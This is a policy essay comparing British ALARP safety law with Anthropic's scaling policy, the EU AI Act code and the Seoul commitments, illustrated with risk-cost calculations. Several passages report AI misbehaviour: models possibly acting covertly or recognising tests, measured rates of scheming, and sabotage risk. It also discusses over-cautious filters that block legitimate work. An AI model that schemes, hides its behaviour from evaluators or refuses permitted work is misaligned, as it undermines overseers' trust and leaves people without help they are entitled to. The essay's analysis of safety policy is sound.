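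The two cost tests also compare different things. Suppose a safeguard costs a competitor $1 million and would cost Anthropic $5 million, but would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Anthropic's clause probably wouldn't apply, because $5 million is not comparable to $1 million. A British regulator would compare the $5 million with the $50 million and expect the operator to pay.

Anthropic adds that it "will not necessarily delay" development or deployment while it tries to catch up. Its firmer promises apply to the most dangerous models, those that have crossed the automated research threshold, which it calls highly capable. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it meets or exceeds their overall standard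 of protection.

### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Each Risk Report has to explain whether Anthropic believes that the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". Anthropic is judging whether its models are worth their risk, whereas HSE, in the cost-benefit comparison under British law, considers whether the next safeguard is worth its cost.

This difference can determine whether a company must add a safeguard. Suppose a model brings $100 million of benefits and causes $30 million of expected harm, and a $1 million safeguard would prevent $10 million of that harm. The model passes the overall comparison without the safeguard because its benefits exceed its expected harm. The British duty would still require the safeguard, because the harm it prevents is ten times its cost.

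Used alone, the overall comparison relaxes the standard, because the greater a model's benefits, the more risk a company can justify, even if much of that risk is easy to remove. Applying both tests would avoid this problem, but Anthropic promises only the overall comparison. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic concluded in August that its continued AI development passed a cost-benefit test. He thinks the company cannot be objective about this, though he sees merit on both sides.

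Language about proportionality has even less effect. Anthropic describes its general approach to governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable". That description supports stronger safeguards for greater dangers, but it does not specify which safeguards the company must adopt or when it may refuse one.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A company can measure risk in absolute or marginal terms. Absolute risk is the total danger a model poses. Marginal risk is the danger it adds, given what people can already do with other models and sources of information. If a freely available model already gives dangerous instructions, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little risk.

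A model's marginal risk can fall while the total risk rises, because the baseline changes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and a company's new model would add 3 in 10,000. Before the company can release it, a careless competitor releases a similar model that raises the chance to 5 in 10,000. The company's model might now add only 1 in 10,000, because many of the people it could have helped already have help from the competitor's model. Its marginal risk has fallen by two-thirds, but the total risk after its release would be 6 in 10,000 instead of 4.

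The same thing can happen within one company if it compares each new model only with the last. If five models in a row each increase the risk by a fifth, no single step may seem large, but the risk ends up about two and a half times its original level.

Anthropic has rules that should make such a rise easier to notice. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. If the company finds that the absolute risk from the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own model adds little, it must explain how its competitors' models and safeguards affected its reasoning. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the small added risk is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the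 report.

These rules require explanation and approval, but they do not limit the total risk a company may accept on the grounds that its competitors are dangerous too. The policy's earlier promise to reduce the company's own absolute risk to an acceptable level did set such a limit, in principle.

For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, a world with access only to "the best AI models as of 2023". It asks whether a model could replace experts whom a team in that world would have to recruit. A model released in 2026 therefore cannot pass merely because another company's model gave the same help in 2025.

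Anthropic's November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest model, shows why a fixed baseline matters. Teams worked on difficult biological scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed poor judgement about which ideas were new. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and wanted to know how high the figures would have to go.

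The baseline is harder to set for automated research. Anthropic treats a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress as a sign that a model may have crossed the threshold, if automation is a plausible cause. It measures the doubling against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to the work. In July 2026 the company clarified that it does not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. This is because it is trying to detect progress that feeds on itself and accelerates.

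Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. He cited a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the model crossed the threshold. But it does show that a lot can change before a trigger of this kind applies.

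### What followed from a "low" rating?

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models show how it treats a danger it considers small. It rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", but believed it would have to "accelerate our progress on risk mitigations" to keep risks low. Anthropic planned to do more while its rating was still at its most reassuring, although its aim was to stop the risk from rising.

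In August 2026 the company changed the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways in which the assessment could be wrong. For instance, the company's models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or might recognise tests more often.

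Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release a more powerful internal model, but was not broadly slowing development. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might have been too dangerous to release, or might simply have been specialised for internal work.

The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it. Whatever the rating, Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain its reasoning, say whether the benefits justify the risk and describe its plans for further mitigation. The "low" rating does not trigger any particular safeguard under the policy.

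Anthropic released the model on 9 November in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. These restrictions are meant to prevent misuse by people, so they were not a response to the misalignment rating.

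Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, knowing this would block some harmless requests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar margin against attempts to get round that model's safeguards. The company said this margin was temporary, while it worked to reduce mistaken refusals. These choices resemble the trade-off in ALARP, but Anthropic decided for itself how much inconvenience was worthwhile.

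Anthropic has also done more than a threshold required when it could not be sure whether a model had crossed it. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It had promised such reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on a subjective judgement about the threshold.

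The August Risk Report also disclosed weaknesses that a duty to keep reducing risk might have exposed sooner. Mowshowitz recounts that traffic from outside contractors who gave feedback on the models ran without biological filters for almost a year because it was labeled for internal use. That traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The company's later checks of how its staff used AI agents also did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computing resources.

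Anthropic said that it was working to extend that monitoring. Under the British duty, a low overall risk would not by itself excuse such a gap. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's security also still did not cover attacks by states, even though the theft of its strongest internal model would be extremely serious. The policy recommends much stronger security when models cross higher thresholds, so a company may leave the weakness in place until then.

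A low probability can also justify considerable spending when the harm is catastrophic. In passages Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. He reports that the company treated 0.2% a year as a high estimate for a catastrophe caused by new biological weapons and cited other, far lower estimates.

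Even if a 1% chance implied only $100 billion of expected damage, a 0.2% chance would imply $20 billion a year. A safeguard that removed one-hundredth of that danger would be worth $200 million a year before any disproportion factor, or proportionally less if the estimate were far lower. A "low" risk therefore can't be treated as "broadly acceptable" without a figure, though this calculation doesn't show how much of the danger comes from Anthropic's models.

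Three weeks after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to a 30 November report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can never reduce risks to zero but "can make them very small" with the right choices. He rejects a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely.

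This pause is the clearest case of a company holding back while rating the risk from its models as low, but it was not a result of that rating. Anthropic's policy leaves the company free to pause in circumstances it does not cover, and the company did so. The company could also end the pause without showing that it had taken every reasonable precaution. Amodei called the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, and proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development.

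### The EU's acceptance line

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Companies can use the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way.

The code's safety and security chapter requires a company to define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though the company may also consider the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Where tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other criteria. It must also explain how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the model's overall systemic risk is, so that it doesn't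 consider the risks only one at a time.

The company has to include a safety margin in these decisions to allow for weaknesses in the tests, changes in the model's abilities after testing, and safeguards that work less well than expected. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with the margin included. If they are not acceptable, or soon will not be, it has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

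The safety margin changes the level at which risks count as acceptable, but the code still requires no further safeguards once risks are below that level. It requires safeguards that are appropriate and can withstand attempts to defeat them, to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable. A company that has achieved this doesn't have to add another safeguard just because it is cheap.

The code's references to the state of the art could support a wider duty. A company must have a state-of-the-art safety framework, and its evaluations must meet at least that standard, so it has to keep up as methods improve. Better tests may reveal dangers that it then has to address. A regulator might also argue that a state-of-the-art framework should include the best available safeguards. But the framework's purpose is to keep risks acceptable, so it is hard to derive a duty to go further than that. The code's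 principle of proportionality mainly concerns how much scrutiny and documentation a risk deserves, so it can reduce a company's work when the risk is small.

| British feature | Anthropic | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | Partial. Thresholds call for safeguards, but firm promises to delay depend on what competitors do. | Yes. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. |
| Lower level | None. | None apart from the acceptance line. |
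| Duty between them | Partial. The company must avoid weakening its safeguards, pursue its own published goals and try to match competitors. | Only to keep risks acceptable. |
| Cost test | Partial. The cost of matching a competitor's safeguard must be comparable. | None for individual safeguards. |
| Burden of proof | Partial. The company explains the remaining risk and whether benefits justify it. | Partial. The company justifies its finding that risks are acceptable. |
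| Periodic review | Yes. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. | Yes. A company monitors its models and reassesses its framework at least once a year. |
| Outside judge | Partial. Reviewers may comment, but company leaders decide. | Yes. The European Commission enforces the AI Act. |

The Commission's role could matter more than the code's wording. A company that calls its risks acceptable has to defend that judgment to the Commission, which could reject the company's threshold as too lenient. The Act also requires companies to "mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't say how far, so the Commission might eventually expect more than the code requires.

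The Act is clearer about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Their providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must also be acceptable. The rules for general-purpose models do not use the same wording.

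## Could a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable work for frontier AI?

Such a duty could work now for safeguards that are cheap and clearly effective, because a company would have to adopt them on almost any estimate of the danger. It would be harder to apply to expensive safeguards, because whether the duty requires them depends on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The uncertainty of that probability is the main objection to the duty, but it is at least as serious a problem for the intolerable-risk thresholds that companies promised in Seoul.

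### What researchers have proposed

Koessler and colleagues describe the British arrangement as an upper and a lower risk threshold. Between them, the duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies. The approach has spread from Britain to nuclear and space safety in the United States and to international shipping.

They present this arrangement as an option for AI and do not recommend it over others. Their main advice is that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them, while estimates of AI risk remain poor. If a model's estimated risk crossed a threshold, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could be able to veto the release. A company might also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lenient based on the risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust that estimate. An ALARP duty fits this advice as long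 as it leaves room for judgement.

Raman and colleagues responded to the Seoul commitments with recommendations for the upper limit. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them. For lower risks, they want regulators to explain how developers should weigh substantial dangers against substantial benefits. They define a "critical" level, distinctly below the intolerable one, for models that substantially increase risk. They say even a small but detectable increase in a dangerous capability should lead to further investigation and "adequate investment in alignment and mitigation" before the increase becomes substantial.

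This amounts to a middle region. The word "adequate" doesn't specify how much a developer must spend. In Britain, that depends on the gross disproportion test. Raman and colleagues also suggest setting the intolerable threshold at about the "substantial" level, to leave a margin before harm becomes severe. A company would then have to act on some risks that a British regulator might leave to ALARP.

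*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) supports ALARP more directly. It draws on safety engineering to criticise the way AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. In other industries, engineers build the argument for a system's safety from the start of development until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly tested finished models and then argued that the models are safe to deploy. Aircraft safety depends on the decisions engineers make throughout development as well as on test flights. ALARP suits the engineers' approach because a developer may find it easier to remove a danger before training a model than afterwards.

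Ziosi and colleagues contrast ALARP with the capability thresholds that most AI companies use, which show that a harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is. This makes it harder for companies to justify a safeguard or decide how strong it should be, because they have not tied it to a particular kind of accident. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as an open problem and do not propose a solution, but they cite work by Caputo and colleagues (2025) on quantitative risk tiers as one attempt. Tiers can divide the risks below an intolerable line, but they create an ALARP duty only if a company must keep looking for improvements within each tier.

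Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They explain that British nuclear regulation relies less on numerical limits than on ALARP, so the regulator has to judge each plant separately. They expand the P as "possible" instead of "practicable", which would be a stricter duty, but they describe the cost test correctly. For AI, they put more weight on clear limits set by governments, defined responses when a product exceeds them, and continuing checks by outsiders. ALARP is one of several ways to run such a system.

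### A safeguard that costs £5 million a year

Suppose a company sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of an event that would kill 10,000 people. It estimates that its model creates a chance of 9 in 100,000, just below the limit. A new safeguard would cost £5 million a year and cut the chance by 5 in 100,000.

The safeguard would avert an average of 0.5 deaths a year (10,000 multiplied by 5 in 100,000). At £2 million for each death averted, this benefit is worth £1 million a year, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 5.

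The safeguard would fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Under the British test, the result depends on the disproportion factor. With the factor of 10 that HSE has suggested for high risks to the public, the company would have to spend up to £10 million, so it would have to install the safeguard. With the factor of 2 for low risks, it could refuse to spend more than £2 million.

The company's estimate of the probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

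| True cut in the yearly chance | Expected deaths averted per year | Value per year | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 5 | £10 million | 0.5 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 0.5 | £1 million | 5 |
| 5 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | £100,000 | 50 |

A tenfold error can change whether the company must adopt the safeguard. At a ratio of 0.5, the benefit is twice the cost, so the safeguard passes even a simple comparison of the two. At a ratio of 50, the company could refuse it even if the rule required safeguards costing up to 10 times their benefit.

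The same error can also hide that the model exceeds the company's intolerable limit. If the true risk is ten times higher than the company thinks, its model has a 9 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe each year, nine times the limit. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should not deploy that model without further mitigation. Bad estimates affect the intolerable limit as much as the cost test, and they matter more there because the limit determines whether the company can release the model at all.

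The company can also work backwards to find how small the safeguard's benefit would have to be for its cost to be grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 10, £5 million a year is too much only if the safeguard is worth less than £500,000 a year, meaning it cuts the yearly chance by less than 2.5 in 100,000. The company's estimate is only twice that threshold, so a small error could matter.

If the safeguard cost £50,000 a year instead, the break-even point would be 2.5 in 10 million. The company would have to install it even if its estimate of the benefit were a hundred times too high. It can therefore be clear whether the duty requires a cheap safeguard even when nobody knows the risk with any precision.

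### Can anyone estimate the risk well enough?

Koessler and colleagues call unreliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds for AI. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts rely on models and expert judgement. Rare disasters and dangers nobody has thought of are especially hard to estimate. Researchers also poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail.

Another difficulty is that no single organisation has all the information needed to estimate the risk. AI companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about terrorists, criminals and weaknesses in society's defences. A British chemical company can study how its own tank might leak, but an AI company estimating the risk of a biological attack would need to know how many people might attempt one, and a government might have to supply that estimate.

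Methods for estimating AI risk are improving. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach by Murray and colleagues in which analysts choose a representative scenario, divide it into steps, and estimate how each would go without AI. They then use test results to judge how much an AI model changes each step and combine these judgments into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cybersecurity risk. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to estimate because there is no relevant historical data.

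Dividing a scenario into steps doesn't remove the uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could ask a different assessor about each of five stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. This would make it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. But if each figure were out by a factor of two in the same direction, multiplying the five together would give an estimate that was out by a factor of 32.

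Measuring how much a safeguard helps is often easier than measuring the original danger. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming is covert behaviour by a model in pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Measurements like these can help a company compare safeguards, although the percentages are not the yearly chance of a disaster.

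Suppose one safeguard costs £5 million and halves a risk, while another costs £1 million and reduces the same risk by a third. The cheaper one removes more than three times as much risk per pound, whatever the original risk was. A company can therefore tell which to adopt first, but it still needs some idea of the original risk to know when it may stop adding safeguards.

British law deals with uncertainty partly by placing the burden of proof on the operator. If an AI company could say only that the ratio for its £5 million safeguard was between 0.5 and 50, it would not have shown that the cost was grossly disproportionate, so it would have to install the safeguard.

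Under this rule, the less anyone knows about a danger, the harder it is to refuse a safeguard against it, so a company might spend more on speculative dangers than on well-understood ones. A regulator would have to decide how much evidence of a danger is needed before the duty applies.

A company can also make some ALARP decisions without numbers. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers and AI researchers both accept qualitative arguments, and they give the example of a model that has learned about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer cannot remove every relevant document from such a large set of training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept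 the remaining risk, including a greater tendency to flatter users, a side effect of training on human feedback.

Under an ALARP duty, the developer would also have to list the other measures it had considered and explain why it rejected them. A reviewer could check that explanation without knowing the probability of an attack. The explanation might still be worthless if the developer wrote it to defend a decision it had already made. Feakins and colleagues warn about this practice, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that they can create a false sense of safety in those cases.

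An upper limit is also open to this kind of abuse. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that compares safety limits in many fields, warns against regulation that invites "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". It recommends keeping AI risk ALARP and valuing caution above perfectly calibrated estimates. An ALARP duty would still give a company reason to exaggerate the cost of a safeguard or understate its benefit. But that would let the company avoid only that safeguard, whereas a falsely low estimate of total risk could let it release a model whose risk is above the limit.

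### Catastrophes that seem to outweigh any cost

Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would appear to make the severity of the risk infinite. If an AI system could cause human extinction, any safeguard might therefore seem worth its cost. They argue that ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer go ahead once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

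ALARP cannot solve the problem if the harm is infinite. Any safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction at all would have infinite value, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The cost test works only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm or decides by judgement instead of multiplying the harm by its probability.

A finite value still leads to a very demanding duty. At £2 million per life, the lives of 8 billion people are worth £16 quadrillion. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £16 million a year. With a factor of 10, a company might have to spend £160 million a year on it. If the safeguard cut the chance by one in a million, the company might have to spend £160 billion a year. Counting future generations would raise these sums further. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future people among the moral judgements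 that make it hard to set an acceptable level of risk.

The duty would also affect how quickly a company released its models. British operators are allowed to count lost production as a cost, so an AI company could presumably count the revenue it lost by testing a model for another month. But if the extra month cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion, the same calculation would justify losing up to £160 million.

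For dangers this large, ALARP comes close to a duty to do everything that works. That is demanding, but a company could still reject a measure that had no real effect on the danger, and it could choose the measures that removed the most risk for the money.

Some people would prefer to rule out such catastrophes however unlikely they are. This preference supports a strict upper limit, and Raman and colleagues take a similar view when they call intolerable risks absolute. But Behrens and Özcan point out that the only way to reduce the risk from advanced AI to zero is to prohibit it, which would also give up its benefits. Unless governments prohibit it, even a strict limit has to allow some probability of disaster.

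Established industries set different limits on that probability. According to Koessler and colleagues, limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, explain that HSE's guidance for major chemical sites lowers the permitted probability in proportion to the number of deaths. HSE's limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year, which extends to 1 in a million a year for 10,000 deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule is much stricter on large accidents because the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. Extending that rule to 10,000 deaths gives 1 in 100 billion a year.

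The British limit is 1 in a million. In the example, the model's risk of 9 in 100,000 is 90 times that limit, and it would still be 40 times the limit after the £5 million safeguard. The company would have to do much more or stop, and the cost test would matter only once the risk was down to 1 in a million. The comparison shows how much a company gains from choosing its own limit, but it doesn't settle what the limit should be, because HSE did not design its limit for AI.

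If the British line continued to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No existing test could show that an AI system met it. Extreme severity is therefore a problem for an intolerable limit as well as for ALARP. Even if a company could never prove it was below the limit, it could still find out whether a particular safeguard would make its model safer.

### What if nobody agrees on good practice?

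AI companies have much less established good practice to follow than British operators do. Feakins and colleagues explain that in other fields, established regulations and standards lead to specific safety requirements for each system. Frontier AI does not yet have an equivalent.

The safeguards are also unreliable. Ziosi and colleagues report that a public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but users can often restore it through prompts or further training. Filtering the training data seems to work better for complex scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Because the evidence is so mixed, two careful companies could disagree about whether a particular safeguard was worth having.

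The British duty still applies where there is no agreed practice, and general engineering principles can help an operator compare its options. An international guide to safety standards ranks precautions by reliability. Under it, engineers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to the user. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI safeguards in a similar order, starting with the training data, then the model, then the system around it. A reviewer could therefore ask a company why it relied on a filter when it could have kept the dangerous material out of the training data.

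A regulator could also replace the cost test with a requirement to use the best available technology. If the leading developers already used the £5 million safeguard, the company would have to use it too, whatever the ratio. Inspectors could check this more easily because they would not need to know the probability of a catastrophe. However, the rule would ignore cost, and it would not require the safest company to improve on existing safeguards.

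European transport regulators use a related rule that a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. The rule makes sense when the existing system has a good safety record. It would be less reassuring for AI, because existing models may already be dangerous and comparing new models with them can hide a rise in total risk.

Industry standards could eventually save AI companies from each having to argue separately about the same safeguard. Engineers in several industries use safety integrity levels, which specify how much a protective system must reduce a risk. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in AI developers' own safety and capability levels. They think industry standards for each hazard would be useful, although they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels.

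A company cannot reliably judge whether its residual risk is below a limit if nobody knows how well the safeguards work, so the absence of good practice is no reason to prefer a limit alone.

### Who benefits and who is harmed?

Adding up expected deaths doesn't show who would die or whether they had anything to gain from the model. A company and its customers may receive most of the benefits, while the harm may fall on people who never use the model. Koessler and colleagues note that the harm could occur almost anywhere in the world. Raman and colleagues add that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

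Britain sets upper limits on the risk to individuals, because nobody should have to bear an excessive risk for other people's benefit. These limits work well for people who live near a chemical plant, but they would do almost nothing about a danger spread across the world. In the example, a 9 in 100,000 chance of killing 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people gives the average person a risk of about 1 in 9 billion a year. That is thousands of times lower than the level HSE considers broadly acceptable.

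If an AI system had a one in a million chance each year of killing everybody, each person's yearly risk from it would also be one in a million, which is broadly acceptable under HSE's test for individuals. Any numerical limit for AI would therefore have to account for the number of people a single event could kill, which engineers call societal risk.

Companies in established industries often confuse individual risk with societal risk. Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, point out that two accidents can create the same risk for an individual even if one harms a single person and the other kills more than 100. For major accidents, they consider societal risk the more appropriate measure and usually the stricter one.

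ALARP corrects part of the unfairness. The cost test counts every death, including the deaths of non-customers, and gross disproportion gives more weight to the harm than to the company's expense. Regulators can also protect particular groups. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits on the risk to people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of those affected as another possible criterion, but an AI company could not ask everyone in the world.

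The unfairness is greater when a company sets its own limit for intolerable risk, because it decides how much danger other people must accept. Behrens and Özcan describe current AI practice as the reverse of practice in the four industries they studied, where public authorities define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it.

### Vagueness and over-caution

Koessler and colleagues report that critics have called ALARP vague and blamed it for harmful risk aversion and stifling innovation. They cite Melchers (2001) on ALARP in risk management and Oakley and Harrison (2020) on a similar principle in medical radiation.

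The charge of vagueness is fair, because an engineer cannot tell from the word "reasonably" whether to install a filter. In Britain, courts, inspectors and decades of good practice have made its meaning clearer. AI companies would start without most of that help, and two of them might reach different conclusions about the same safeguard, which would make their decisions hard for outsiders to compare. Ziosi and colleagues already see this problem with companies' thresholds and suggest that more consistency, as in aviation, could help.

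Numerical limits can also mislead people. Stanley and colleagues found that industrial companies often set their risk targets incorrectly, even though HSE has published guidance for years. The limit for each individual stays the same however many others are exposed, but some companies assume that a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for one person must become 1 in a million for ten people. An incorrect target can leave a plant without enough protection if it is too lenient, or make a company buy expensive equipment it doesn't need if it is too strict. AI companies have much less guidance for choosing their thresholds.

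Over-caution is a danger too, as the UK government's nuclear review found, and AI safeguards can themselves do harm. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may also block a scientist working on a vaccine.

A sensible ALARP assessment would subtract any deaths the safeguard causes from those it prevents. If the £5 million safeguard prevented 0.5 expected deaths a year but delayed medical research that would have prevented 0.6, it would do more harm than good, and no disproportion factor could justify it. The company should not count the lost lives as part of the safeguard's financial cost, because a disproportion factor of 10 could then require it to let almost ten people die to save one.

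If the limit for intolerable risk is too strict, it may stop a useful model altogether. An ALARP duty usually concerns one safeguard at a time, so being too cautious may do less harm. The duty can also encourage innovation in safety, because every company may have to adopt a safeguard once it becomes cheaper.

The harm from this vagueness depends on who interprets the duty. British operators answer to inspectors and courts, but an AI company that adopted the same wording voluntarily and judged its own compliance could call almost any safeguard unreasonable.

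## Why was the region below the intolerable line left largely unspecified?

The most likely explanation is that the Seoul commitments grew out of the responsible scaling policies of 2023. AI safety researchers designed those policies so that a company would need costly safeguards only once its model showed a dangerous capability. This conditional design also made the pledge easier to sign, because companies that disagreed about the danger could still accept the same trigger. The lack of a regulator and the immature state of the science are weaker explanations. This is inference from published texts, since no draft of the pledge or record of its negotiation appears to be public.

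### What is known about the drafting

South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, came closest to saying who wrote the pledge. In the UK government's announcement, he described it as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two host governments. The British side said the governments had "secured commitment" from the companies, which gives the governments a larger role. Neither description shows who proposed the passages on thresholds or whether anyone suggested a further duty.

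The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), a newsletter whose author attended the summit, reported that the agreements were "largely set in stone before delegates even arrived". Before the summit, the trade body techUK also hosted a meeting with Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, where companies raised questions for her department to consider. The published account of that meeting covers the government's plans in general, so it doesn't show that anyone discussed the wording of the pledge.

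Officials explained little afterwards. When a reporter asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, Donelan's department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Two days after the companies signed, the government stressed in Parliament that they had "agreed in writing" not to develop or deploy models that "test the thresholds", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit Debate* (2024). The junior minister also told the House of Commons that day that companies had promised to hold back models "if the risks are too high", but mentioned no obligations below that level. This is weak evidence of what the drafters intended, because a minister with a few minutes to present a new pledge would probably choose its most dramatic promise.

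### From scaling policies to the pledge

The idea behind the pledge is about a year older than the summit. Chris Painter, policy director of the evaluation non-profit METR, recalls that METR developed the original request to companies in early 2023, with advice from the researcher Paul Christiano and others. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) says the central question was which capabilities a developer would be unprepared to handle safely. The developer would then set thresholds for those capabilities and decide in advance what protections each one required.

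Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement responding to the British government, explains that the company modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on American biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and level 3 covered those that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left level 4 undefined because it was too far from existing systems. The company doesn't mention British workplace safety law in this account.

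The British government then took up the idea. Donelan asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, which they did on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes "responsible capability scaling" as a new framework that several companies were already putting into action. The government published guidance on the framework the same day, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The table compares that guidance with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a month earlier, and with the Seoul text.

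| Part of the scheme | METR, September 2023 | UK guidance, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of dangerous capabilities that make further scaling unsafe | "Risk thresholds" that the company sets in advance | Thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated |
| Early warning | Tests that promptly catch warning signs | Continual monitoring, with lower "buffer" thresholds | Monitoring how close a model is to a breach |
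| Safeguards | Protections needed to contain catastrophic risks | Specific mitigations at each threshold, then a check of the residual risk | Mitigations that keep residual risk below the threshold |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Prepare to pause development or deployment | Do not develop or deploy |
| Accountability | Ways for outsiders to verify and criticise | Internal governance and outside verification | Internal governance, and an account of how outsiders take part, "if at all" |

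The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and people involved noticed it. Painter says the Seoul signatories committed to "a very similar set of ideas", and in the UK government's announcement, OpenAI's head of global affairs compared the pledge with the company's Preparedness Framework.

The guidance also suggests why the companies promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. The UK government proposed lower buffer thresholds that would trigger action early, so that companies would not cross the most worrying thresholds before safeguards were in place. If the Seoul drafters had the same purpose, they meant the monitoring only as a warning.

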